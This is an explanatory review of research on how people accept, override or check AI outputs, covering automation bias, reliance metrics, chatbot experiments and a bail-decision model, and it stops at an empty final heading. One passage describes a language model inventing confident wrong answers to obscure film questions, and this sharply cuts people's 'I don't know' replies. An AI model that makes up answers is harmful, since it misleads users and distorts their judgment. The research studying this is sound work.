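# Accepting, Overriding and Checking AI Outputs: Effects on Human Judgment and on Organisations

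## What are the possible responses to an AI output, and how are they measured?

AI systems now advise people on medical images, loan applications, job candidates and legal questions, among other things. In most of these settings, a person decides what to do with the system's recommendation, score, warning or written answer. Researchers call this AI-assisted decision-making. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) defines the "human in the loop" as a person with the power to override the system's recommendations. The hope is that people will keep the correct outputs and catch the wrong ones. How far they do is an empirical question, and researchers were already asking a version of it in the 1990s about computers in aircraft cockpits.

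### One scan, five responses

A radiologist reads a chest CT scan. Software has marked a six-millimetre spot in the right lung, rated it suspicious and recommended a follow-up scan.

*Acceptance* means deciding as the output proposes. The radiologist accepts the output if she orders the follow-up, whether she studied the lung and concluded for herself that the spot looks bad or signed after a glance at the mark. The term describes her decision, not how she reached it. An extreme form is what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer in place of their own reasoning, with little scrutiny. Acceptance also doesn't require sharing the software's reasons. She might think little of the spot and order the scan because the patient smoked for forty years. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates an adviser's decision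 from its reasons. In the study, 121 people chose among AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, with 40% of the choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured.

*Override* means considering the output and deciding against it. The radiologist looks at the marked spot, takes it for a small blood vessel seen end-on, and orders nothing. Overriding demands more of her than accepting would, because she needs her own view and a reason to prefer it, on this scan, to the output of a system that may do better than she does on average. Sometimes the reason is weak, as when an override comes from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would take from a person.

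*Disregard* means deciding without taking the output into account. For example, a radiologist may leave the software's panel closed and read the scan unaided. Her report may still match the software's by coincidence, and an auditor who only compares the two will then record this as acceptance.

*Verification* means testing the output against evidence that does not depend on it. For example, a radiologist might compare a spot marked by the software with a scan of the same patient from three years ago. If the spot was already there and has not grown, cancer is unlikely, whatever the software's rating. She needs time, access to the old scan, and enough knowledge to realise that she should check it. After verifying, she still has to accept or override the output. Looking again at the marked spot is a weaker test than it seems because, although the image is independent of the software, the mark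 has already drawn her attention there and led her to expect something.

*Confirmation-seeking* means looking for support for an output, often from a source that may share its errors. For example, a radiologist might run a second program trained on the same public collection of scans, or ask a colleague, "The software has this down as suspicious, do you agree?" This takes little effort and feels like checking, but if two judges' errors are correlated, meaning they tend to go wrong on the same cases, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Two programs that both mistake a certain kind of scar for a tumour will agree about every such scar.

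### Reliance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

Reliance means acting on an AI output, which an observer can see. Trust is a state of mind, which Park and colleagues describe as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and measuring it takes a questionnaire or an interview. People can rely on advice without trusting its source. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is her best option. Someone can also trust an adviser in general and think a particular piece of advice is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on an output. For example, a radiologist with forty scans left at the end of a shift may accept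 the output of software she doesn't trust.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated their trust in a system and their intention to rely on it. Their scores correlated with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), but accounted for only about 18% of the variation in that behaviour (r²). A survey in which staff rate their trust in a new system is therefore poor evidence of how they use it, and even poorer evidence of whether they rely on it when they should. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same criticism of their field in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, noting that a person can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

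### Automation bias

Some of the errors that worry people about AI also occur with older forms of automation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who put pilots through simulated flights in the 1990s, used the term *automation bias* for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they follow the aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid gave no alert, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software didn't mark. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

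Skitka describes an early laboratory test in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the same decade. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students were clearly told that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that required a response and gave wrong directives on another six.

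Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though accurate gauges in view contradicted them. Only one participant followed none.

Accounts of automation bias should also include two other results from the report. The aided students gave more correct responses overall than the unaided students (88.67 out of 100 against 83.68), so the aid was worth having even though it created new errors. They also underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so excessive trust in the aid probably does not explain their errors. More likely, the joystick task kept them busy and they read the aid's messages instead of checking the gauges, though the experiment did not track where they looked.

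### First answer, advice, final answer

By comparing a group with the aid and a group without it, Skitka could show what the aid did to averages. The comparison cannot show, for one aided student and one missed event, whether she would have caught it alone. For that, researchers use an experiment in two steps. The participant studies a case and commits to an answer. Then the AI's advice appears, and the participant gives a final answer, which may repeat the first or change it. The design comes from older research on advice between people, where the person who decides goes by the name of "judge" and the source of advice by the name of "advisor". It has become the standard: Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 experiments. (Also in 20 of the 22, though not the same 20 by necessity, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers and not professionals in the task. Seven used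 a simulated AI.)

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure of how far someone moved is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant estimates a quantity at 100, sees the AI's estimate of 160, and revises their own to 145. The participant has moved 45 of the 60 units between their first estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 45/60 = 0.75. A value of 0 means no movement, 1 means full adoption of the advice, and 0.5 means splitting the difference. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined.

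Weight of advice does not measure whether moving toward the advice made the estimate more accurate. The participant in the example scores 0.75 whatever the true value was. If it was 150, the revision reduced the error from 50 to 5, but if it was 110, the same revision increased the error from 10 to 35.

In many studies and nearly all real workplaces, people see the AI's advice before they give their own answer, so there is no record of what they would have decided alone. If a radiologist and the software both label a finding "suspicious", nobody can tell whether the software changed her mind or she would have reached the same conclusion without it. Schemmer and colleagues think this matters ethically as well as statistically. When the final decision is wrong, it matters whether the AI led a competent person away from the right answer or that person would have got it wrong anyway.

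The two-step design also has a defect, because it changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study advice that arrives together with the case, partly because most real decisions are made that way and partly because people may anchor on a first answer once they have given it. If they do, two-step experiments will underestimate how readily people follow advice shown from the start. This is a reason for caution when applying laboratory figures to a hospital, and there is no obvious correction factor.

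### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

Organisations that want to know how their staff use an AI often have only one measure available, the share of outputs that staff accept. Researchers also use this measure, but it provides very little information about how people use the AI.

Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two reviewers each accept 90 of its outputs and override 10. The first reviewer overrides exactly the 10 wrong outputs. Reversing a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right, so she scores 100. The second reviewer overrides 10 outputs that were right, which adds 10 errors to the AI's 10, so he scores 80. Both reviewers have an acceptance rate of 90%, even though the first scored 10 points higher than the AI would have without review and the second scored 10 points lower.

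On yes-or-no tasks, the correct final decisions are the correct AI outputs that the person accepted plus the wrong outputs that the person overrode. From this, Schoeffer and colleagues derive the possible range of final accuracy for any combination of AI accuracy and acceptance rate. When both are 90%, final accuracy can range from 80% to 100%.

The same calculation gives a benchmark for a reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones and overrides 10 at random. On average, nine of those outputs will have been right and one wrong, so her expected score is 90 − 9 + 1 = 82. That is close to the bottom of the range and eight points below the score for accepting everything. Random overriding always lowers expected accuracy when the AI is right more than half the time. Even a perfect reviewer gains nothing by overriding 20 of the 100 outputs, because she can fix at most 10 errors and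 must introduce at least 10. If she overrides more than 20, her score will be lower than the AI's.

Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people accepted 85.9% of the outputs of an AI that was right about two-thirds of the time. The final decisions were right 61.5% of the time, less often than the AI alone and about as often as if people had overridden it at random.

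### Measuring appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting outputs that are right and overriding outputs that are wrong. Many experiments measure it by splitting the cases by whether the AI was right and counting acceptances in each group. This is much better than using a single acceptance rate, but it still counts as appropriate reliance the cases in which people would have given the right answer without any AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore keep only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice, and calculate two shares from them.

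*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person stayed with the first answer, out of all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Here is a participant who disagreed with the AI on 40 cases:

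| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name of the outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance | 24 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | 6 |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance | 3 |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | 7 |

Relative AI reliance is 24 of 30, or 0.8. Relative self-reliance is 3 of 10, or 0.3. The participant gained 24 correct answers by following the AI and lost 7, so final accuracy improved by 17 cases. Final accuracy alone doesn't show that the participant gave up a correct answer in 7 of the 10 cases where the AI contradicted it. If the AI erred more often, the same habit would lose the participant many more correct answers.

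A design change can improve one measure and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that point to the features behind an output with explanations that show examples. With examples, people switched to correct advice more often than with features alone, but they kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, with the loss in self-reliance somewhere between 1 and about 25 percentage points. An average of the two measures would have hidden most of this. An overall score can also hide a lack of improvement on wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another, but the gain came from the trials on which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, people overrode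 it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Adding relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance gives a check on whether people can tell right advice from wrong. The sum is 1 for someone who switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to sort genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with an AI that was right on half of the selected cases. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. Participants therefore switched 29.59% of the time when the AI was right and 28.13% of the time when it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answers, and the quality of the advice made almost no difference. Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching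 rates suggest otherwise. With explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, the switching rates were 38.87% for right advice and 30.55% for wrong advice, which suggests some ability to tell them apart, though not much.

Nobody should expect a perfect score because, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, people can only learn to spot errors that follow some pattern. If an AI's errors are truly random, even careful people cannot spot them, and the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI.

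Terminology in this field is not settled, so figures from different experiments may not be comparable even when they have the same label. Under the older scheme, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person who was wrong at first, received wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as over-relying. Schemmer and colleagues exclude that case because, they argue, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring reliance, but it removes every instance of *false confirmation*, in which an AI agrees with a human judgment that is wrong. For example, if a radiologist and her software both miss a lung tumour, she will probably close the file, and Schemmer and colleagues' two measures will not count the error.

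These measures also cannot distinguish all five responses. A participant who disregards the advice will have a relative self-reliance of 1 and a relative AI reliance of 0, and so will one who considers every output but always rejects it. Verification can be detected only if the experimenter records what people consulted before the final answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* examined this. Participants who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on the system more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. An explanation comes from the same system as the advice, so consulting it is closer to confirmation-seeking than to verification. An experiment that records only first and final answers cannot distinguish the two.

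## What happens to a person's own judgment when they accept an AI answer?

People who work out their own answer before asking an AI can compare the two, and a mismatch gives them a reason to look again. If they ask first, they have no answer of their own to compare, so they have to decide to examine the AI's answer without any sign that something is wrong.

In one simple puzzle, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen. The intuitive answer for the price of the pen is 20p, but the notebook would then cost £2.20 and the total would be £2.40. The correct answer is 10p. Psychologists often explain performance on such puzzles with two kinds of thinking, a fast, intuitive kind called System 1 and a slow, deliberate kind called System 2. In many versions of this theory, deliberation starts only when a person notices a conflict or feels unsure. If a chatbot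 answers "20p" with fluent reasoning, it confirms the intuition of a person who already had 20p in mind and supplies an answer to a person who had none. In either case, the person may never feel the doubt that would have prompted them to do the arithmetic.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) build a theory on this idea. They treat AI as a "System 3" outside the head, whose quick, confident answers can pre-empt intuition and make deliberation seem unnecessary. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before You Think* that the theory faces significant challenges as currently framed, and they prefer an account called System 0. Shaw and Nave's experimental results are useful whichever account is right.

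### Handing over a step or handing over the conclusion

People gave parts of their thinking to tools long before chatbots, a practice psychologists call *cognitive offloading*. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises it as outsourcing a narrow, well-defined task, such as a sum, while keeping control of the whole problem. In cognitive surrender, the person hands over the conclusion.

A radiologist who lets software measure the diameter of a spot on a scan has offloaded a step, because she still has to decide what the measurement means for the patient. If she reads "follow-up recommended" and signs without thinking about the spot, she has surrendered the conclusion. She can use the same program in both ways. The amount of work she hands over doesn't determine which she has done, because software can do a long calculation and leave the decision to her, or give a one-word answer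 that replaces her decision.

Nave adds a further condition in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), which is that the person adopts the AI's decision as their own without recognising the transfer. This lack of awareness would be hard to establish from answers alone. Shaw thinks people slide from offloading into surrender. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), he describes someone who finds an AI reliable for writing code and then trusts it on mental health questions, where its accuracy may be quite different. This is plausible, but experiments that last a few minutes cannot test it.

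### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments. In each, participants typed answers to seven puzzles of the notebook-and-pen type, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Most could also choose to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, in a chat window. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. On any other subject it behaved normally.

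The first experiment had 359 participants. The 121 who worked without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Participants with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The two chatbot percentages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, which made up nearly half of the total.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers to 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it. People who happened to get wrong advice on more puzzles were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and their ratings did not differ significantly between puzzles with right and wrong advice, so confidence was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had erred.

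### How often did people follow wrong answers?

People followed the chatbot's wrong answers 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all three experiments and a small online replication, which together covered 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. Reports of this research give both figures. The pooled figure is lower mainly because it includes participants who received money and feedback for accuracy, and who followed wrong answers less often. In the pooled data, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

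Both percentages count only the puzzles on which someone had consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, people consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong, so they ended up with its wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. (Shaw's "over 80%", in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, is a slight rounding up of the 79.8%.)

The percentages also don't show how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the mistakes people tend to make on these puzzles, and participants without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Many of those who "followed" a wrong answer would have given it anyway, and the chatbot falsely confirmed it.

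Having a wrong chatbot available lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, and people consulted it on 52.8% of them. If it made no difference on the puzzles where people didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by roughly 27 points (14.3/0.528) on the puzzles where they did. So out of 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot, about 80 ended with the person giving its answer, but only about 27 made the person miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right. Those 27 can't be identified because the experiment didn't record people's answers before they consulted the chatbot.

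Shaw and Nave define "surrender" and "offloading" by how a person thinks, but they classify people only by their final answers. They count every followed wrong answer as surrender and every successful override as offloading. Someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed would therefore count as surrendering, even though she had reasoned. Someone who solved the puzzle alone and opened the chat out of curiosity would count as offloading, even though he had handed over nothing.

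The differences between people do fit the theory. In the pooled data, participants were more likely to follow wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short test of reasoning ability or reported enjoying effortful thought.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

If people follow wrong answers because they haven't stopped to think, they should do so more often when they have less time and less often when they have a reason to be careful. In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Participants in both experiments also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison.

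| Group | Right without chatbot | Right with correct chatbot | Right with wrong chatbot | Right on all chatbot puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | not given for whole group | not given for whole group | 51.9% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | not given for whole group | not given for whole group | 38.9% |
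| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

People followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the deadline (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But with the deadline, they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one less often, in 6.2% of consultations where the chatbot was wrong, and more often rejected it without finding the right one. Some of these people may have run out of time, which Shaw and Nave scored as an error. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, correct answers from it offset the deadline's effect on accuracy. Under time pressure, they solved 71.3% of puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

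Reward and feedback raised the rate at which people overrode wrong AI answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment introduced the reward and the feedback together, so it cannot show which of them caused the improvement.

The table shows no sign that reward and feedback reduced the harm from wrong chatbot answers. When the chatbot was wrong, people scored 11.7 points below their unaided accuracy without reward and feedback, and 18.7 points below with them. The comparison is noisy because each person solved only one unaided puzzle. People given reward and feedback did better at the puzzles generally, but they lost much of that improvement when the chatbot was wrong.

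### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers as right or wrong, but often a person can also give no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people do this, which they call suspension of judgment, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They counted blank replies and nonsense as well as "I don't know", but not hedged guesses such as "green?".

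Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, and gave everyone the same six questions about small visual details in films. One was about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and another was about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

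In the first experiment, people without the AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask it. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the team repeated the experiment with stored replies and found a larger difference, 44% compared with 3%.

In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence, and half of them played for money. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know". Among the unpaid participants, access to the AI cut right answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Marcoccia and colleagues write in their abstract that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the paid participants (37.7 to 73.5), but for the unpaid ones it rose to about two and a half times its level without AI.

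Without AI, people had a good sense of how little they knew. Their average confidence (29.6%) was very close to the share of questions they got right (28%). With AI, their average confidence was 75.9%, but they got only 10% of questions right.

Paying participants helped somewhat. In the second experiment, payment had no clear effect on how often people suspended judgment, perhaps because the instructions mentioned it only once. In the third, every question came with a reminder of the payment, and paying participants raised suspension from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. In both experiments, paid participants also asked the AI less often and got more answers right when they had access to it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on suspension, but they found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

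In all of these experiments, people chose whether to ask. Search engines and office software increasingly show AI answers without a request, so the last experiment displayed the advice automatically beside each question. The outcomes per 100 questions were as follows, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder:

| Outcome | No AI, no money | AI shown, no money | No AI, money | AI shown, money |
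|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |
| Right | 27 | 7 | 27 | 14 |
| Wrong | 38 | 92 | 34 | 79 |

Without money at stake, the unrequested advice produced about 53 extra wrong answers per 100 questions. On balance, about 33 of these replaced an "I don't know" and 20 replaced a right answer, so some people gave up answers that they knew or could have reached. Under the payment rule, the average person would lose about 39 cents over the six questions with AI advice and about 4 cents without it.

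Even the 7% of answers that were right may reflect little independent judgment. Two of the 18 stored replies contain an answer that is correct under the scoring key (a green turtle and a mainly white football kit). Someone who copied the advice every time would have scored between 6% and 11%.

### Is it a mistake to follow a source that is usually right?

Both teams raised the AI's error rate far above what users normally see. Shaw and Nave instructed GPT-4o to give wrong answers to about half of the puzzles, so its real ability did not affect the results. Marcoccia and colleagues searched for questions that a particular model could not answer. When they put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the vehicle question wrong but often answered the others correctly.

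Following a source that is usually right can be rational for someone who cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. Participants in the first puzzle experiment were right 46% of the time on their own. Anyone used to a chatbot that handles most questions well had good reason to expect it to do better than that, and nobody had warned them otherwise.

In Shaw and Nave's study, people with access to the rigged chatbot got about 51% of the puzzles right, averaged over right and wrong advice, compared with 46% for people without it. The results are therefore not evidence that people would do better without the chatbot. Right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. If people had responded to advice in the same way however often the chatbot was right, any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised their average accuracy,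 and one that was right 95% of the time would have raised it by about 23 points.

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal where a system outperforms people. In Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw says the issue is calibration and recommends that people form their own answer first where skills or critical thinking matter. Nave told The Capitol Forum that surrendering to an AI makes sense if the AI is right. This is of limited help to a person deciding whether to rely on an answer, because they don't yet know whether it is right. They can consider how often the AI is right on questions of this kind and how much effort it would take to check.

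Checking these puzzles takes little effort. Anyone who adds £2.20 and 20p will see that the total is wrong. When an error is that easy to catch, the AI's good average record is a weak excuse for missing it, although a participant with nothing to gain from a right answer might reasonably not bother. Deference is harder to defend as rational in the group that received rewards and feedback. These people had a reason to check, and the feedback could show them that the chatbot was unreliable. They did no better with the chatbot than without it (63.3% against 64.2%), yet they still followed about 58% of the wrong answers they received. Even so, each person had only six puzzles with the chatbot, and so only about three chances to see it fail and lose a well-founded trust in it.

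Marcoccia and colleagues reply that the collapse in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. That does not follow, because the participants did not know that the researchers had selected questions to defeat the model. Whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person could know when making it. The participants never saw the model's name, and to them it was an ordinary AI answering ordinary film questions. The design separates reliance from accuracy in the data, but participants may still have relied on the AI because they expected it to be accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers would fall as far with an AI that is usually correct.

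Skitka's older flight simulations bear on that gap. The monitoring aid was rarely wrong, but students still followed most of its wrong directives. So a low error rate doesn't protect people from the remaining errors, even when relying on the aid helps on average. However, the experiment did not offer "I don't know" as an answer.

People suspended judgment less often with the AI, but this does not show whether their deference was rational. Someone who reasonably believed the AI to be 90% reliable would also stop saying "I don't know". Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever a person is more than 50% sure, and paid participants with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5. Given what they believed, most of them were right to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings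 fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that people believed what they read and their threshold stayed the same. To distinguish between these explanations, a test would have to compare how often people decline to answer at the same level of confidence, with and without AI.

The fall does show an effect that measures of deference miss. Those measures, including the switching rates described earlier, record whether a person gives up their first answer. Someone who doesn't know has no first answer to give up, and if an experiment requires one, they have to guess. On the film questions, people who didn't know accounted for more of the added errors than people who abandoned a right answer. The loss also affects colleagues, who would learn from an "I don't know" that somebody still has to find out. If a junior doctor would have written "unclear, please review" but writes "benign" after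 reading an AI's output, the consultant who opens the file sees a finding and has no reason to suspect that the doctor never had a view.

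## Why can it cost more to override an AI than to follow it?

People can conclude that an AI is probably wrong and still do what it recommends. One reason is that a mistake may have worse consequences for them if they went against a recommendation than if they followed one. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after setting low bail for a person who then committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment. An assessment that supported low bail would have given the prosecutor a defence.

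The *cost of deviation* is the extra personal loss that a decision-maker expects from an error if she goes against a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this cost formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* and show how it can make a well-informed person follow advice that she has good reason to reject.

### A model of a bail decision

A judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Releasing is the *risky* action, because the defendant may commit a crime or fail to appear in court. Detaining is the *safe* action. Before the judge decides, software recommends one of the two actions, drawing on a large database of past cases. The judge also has information that the software lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in the courtroom.

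Two kinds of error are possible. Detaining someone who would have caused no trouble costs c_I, and releasing someone who goes on to offend or abscond costs c_II. Everyone bears these losses, whatever the software recommended. The judge also expects a personal loss if she errs against the recommendation: Δ_II if she releases against a "detain" recommendation and it goes wrong, and Δ_I if she detains against a "release" recommendation and the defendant was harmless. With invented values of c_I = 1, c_II = 3, Δ_I = 1 and Δ_II = 2, her losses are as follows:

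| The judge's error | After "detain" | After "release" |
|---|---|---|
| Detains a harmless defendant | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Releases a defendant who offends or absconds | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |

Let p be the probability that a released defendant would offend or abscond. Without any extra losses, releasing costs p × c_II on average and detaining costs (1 − p) × c_I. Releasing is the better choice when p × c_II is no greater than (1 − p) × c_I, which rearranges to:

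p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II) = 1/4 = 25%

After a "detain" recommendation, the judge replaces c_II with c_II + Δ_II, and her threshold for release falls:

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II) = 1/6 ≈ 16.7%

After a "release" recommendation, she replaces c_I with c_I + Δ_I, and the threshold rises:

p ≤ (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I) = 2/5 = 40%

Suppose the software recommends detention and the judge, after weighing that recommendation with everything else, puts the risk at 20%. Releasing would cost society 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average and detaining would cost 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so she should release. But releasing would cost her personally 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, so she detains. The opposite mistake can follow a "release" recommendation. At a risk of 30% she should detain, but she releases because 30% is below her new threshold of 40%.

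In this example, the 20% already includes what the judge learned from the software. If the recommendation had raised her estimate of the risk from 12% to 20%, she would have used the advice as its designers intended. If it had raised her estimate from 20% to 30%, detaining the defendant would have been the right response and should not be called over-reliance. The distortion in the model is the further change in her threshold, which is unrelated to how dangerous the defendant is.

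### Where the extra losses come from

McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional reasons for the extra losses. A bad outcome can trigger an audit, a complaint or a lawsuit, and the people who review the decision know how it turned out, which the decision-maker did not know when making it. A manager whose new employee performs badly can explain the hire more easily if the screening software approved the candidate.

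The two penalties are unlikely to be equal. If a judge detains someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out, because the defendant was in jail. A manager who rejects a good applicant never sees the work the applicant would have done, and a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to answer to an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. In all these jobs, Δ_II will probably be much larger than Δ_I, so people will find it harder to override a warning than a reassurance.

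The extra losses could also arise without any audit or court. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and they judge both against a reference point. If the recommended action becomes that reference point, an error made by overriding it feels like a loss relative to following it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that someone who weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains will act as if Δ_I = (λ − 1)c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1)c_II. If losses count double, the judge in the example will release after a "detain" recommendation only if the risk is below 14.3%.

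An organisation can also penalise every override, for instance by requiring a form, whether or not the override proves to be a mistake. When only errors carry a penalty, a judge who is certain that a defendant is harmless will release him whatever the software recommends, because she expects no error. But if the penalty for overriding is greater than c_I, she will follow a recommendation to detain him even though she knows it is wrong.

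### What the judge knows and the file does not show

Software recommends that a judge detain two defendants. In court, the judge learns that one of them has a steady job and a sister who will drive him to his hearings, and she puts his risk at 20%. She puts the other's at 60%. She detains both, so her decisions don't show that she rated their risks differently. An auditor who reads the record will see that she accepted both recommendations and may conclude that she agrees with the software.

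This is how private information gets lost in the model. The judge still has it, but it affects her decision only when it is strong enough to push her estimate past the distorted threshold. The larger the penalty, the more certain she must be to override the recommendation. With Δ_II = 16 instead of 2, she would release against a "detain" recommendation only when she put the risk at 5% or less. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties never make people follow recommendations less often and never reduce the total loss to society. The damage tends to be greatest in uncertain cases, where both actions carry a real chance of error and the wish to avoid blame can determine which one she chooses.

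They also prove that a recommendation can be worse than none. Suppose a poor tool recommends detention, which moves the judge's estimate only from 19% to 20%. On her own she would have released the defendant, which was the right decision, but now she detains him. Advice this weak will rarely correct a wrong decision, but overriding it carries the same threat of blame as overriding good advice. This could not happen without the extra losses, because a judge who understood how reliable the tool was could give a weak recommendation little weight.

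This argument assumes that people weigh the evidence well and err only because they fear blame, but real judges may not weigh it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most judges' overrides in the bail decisions they studied were no better than random. For such judges, a penalty on overriding might prevent more errors than it causes. McLaughlin and Spiess also allow that pressure to follow the recommendation can improve decisions if the decision-maker already views the costs differently from society, even though some information is still lost.

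### When withholding a recommendation helps

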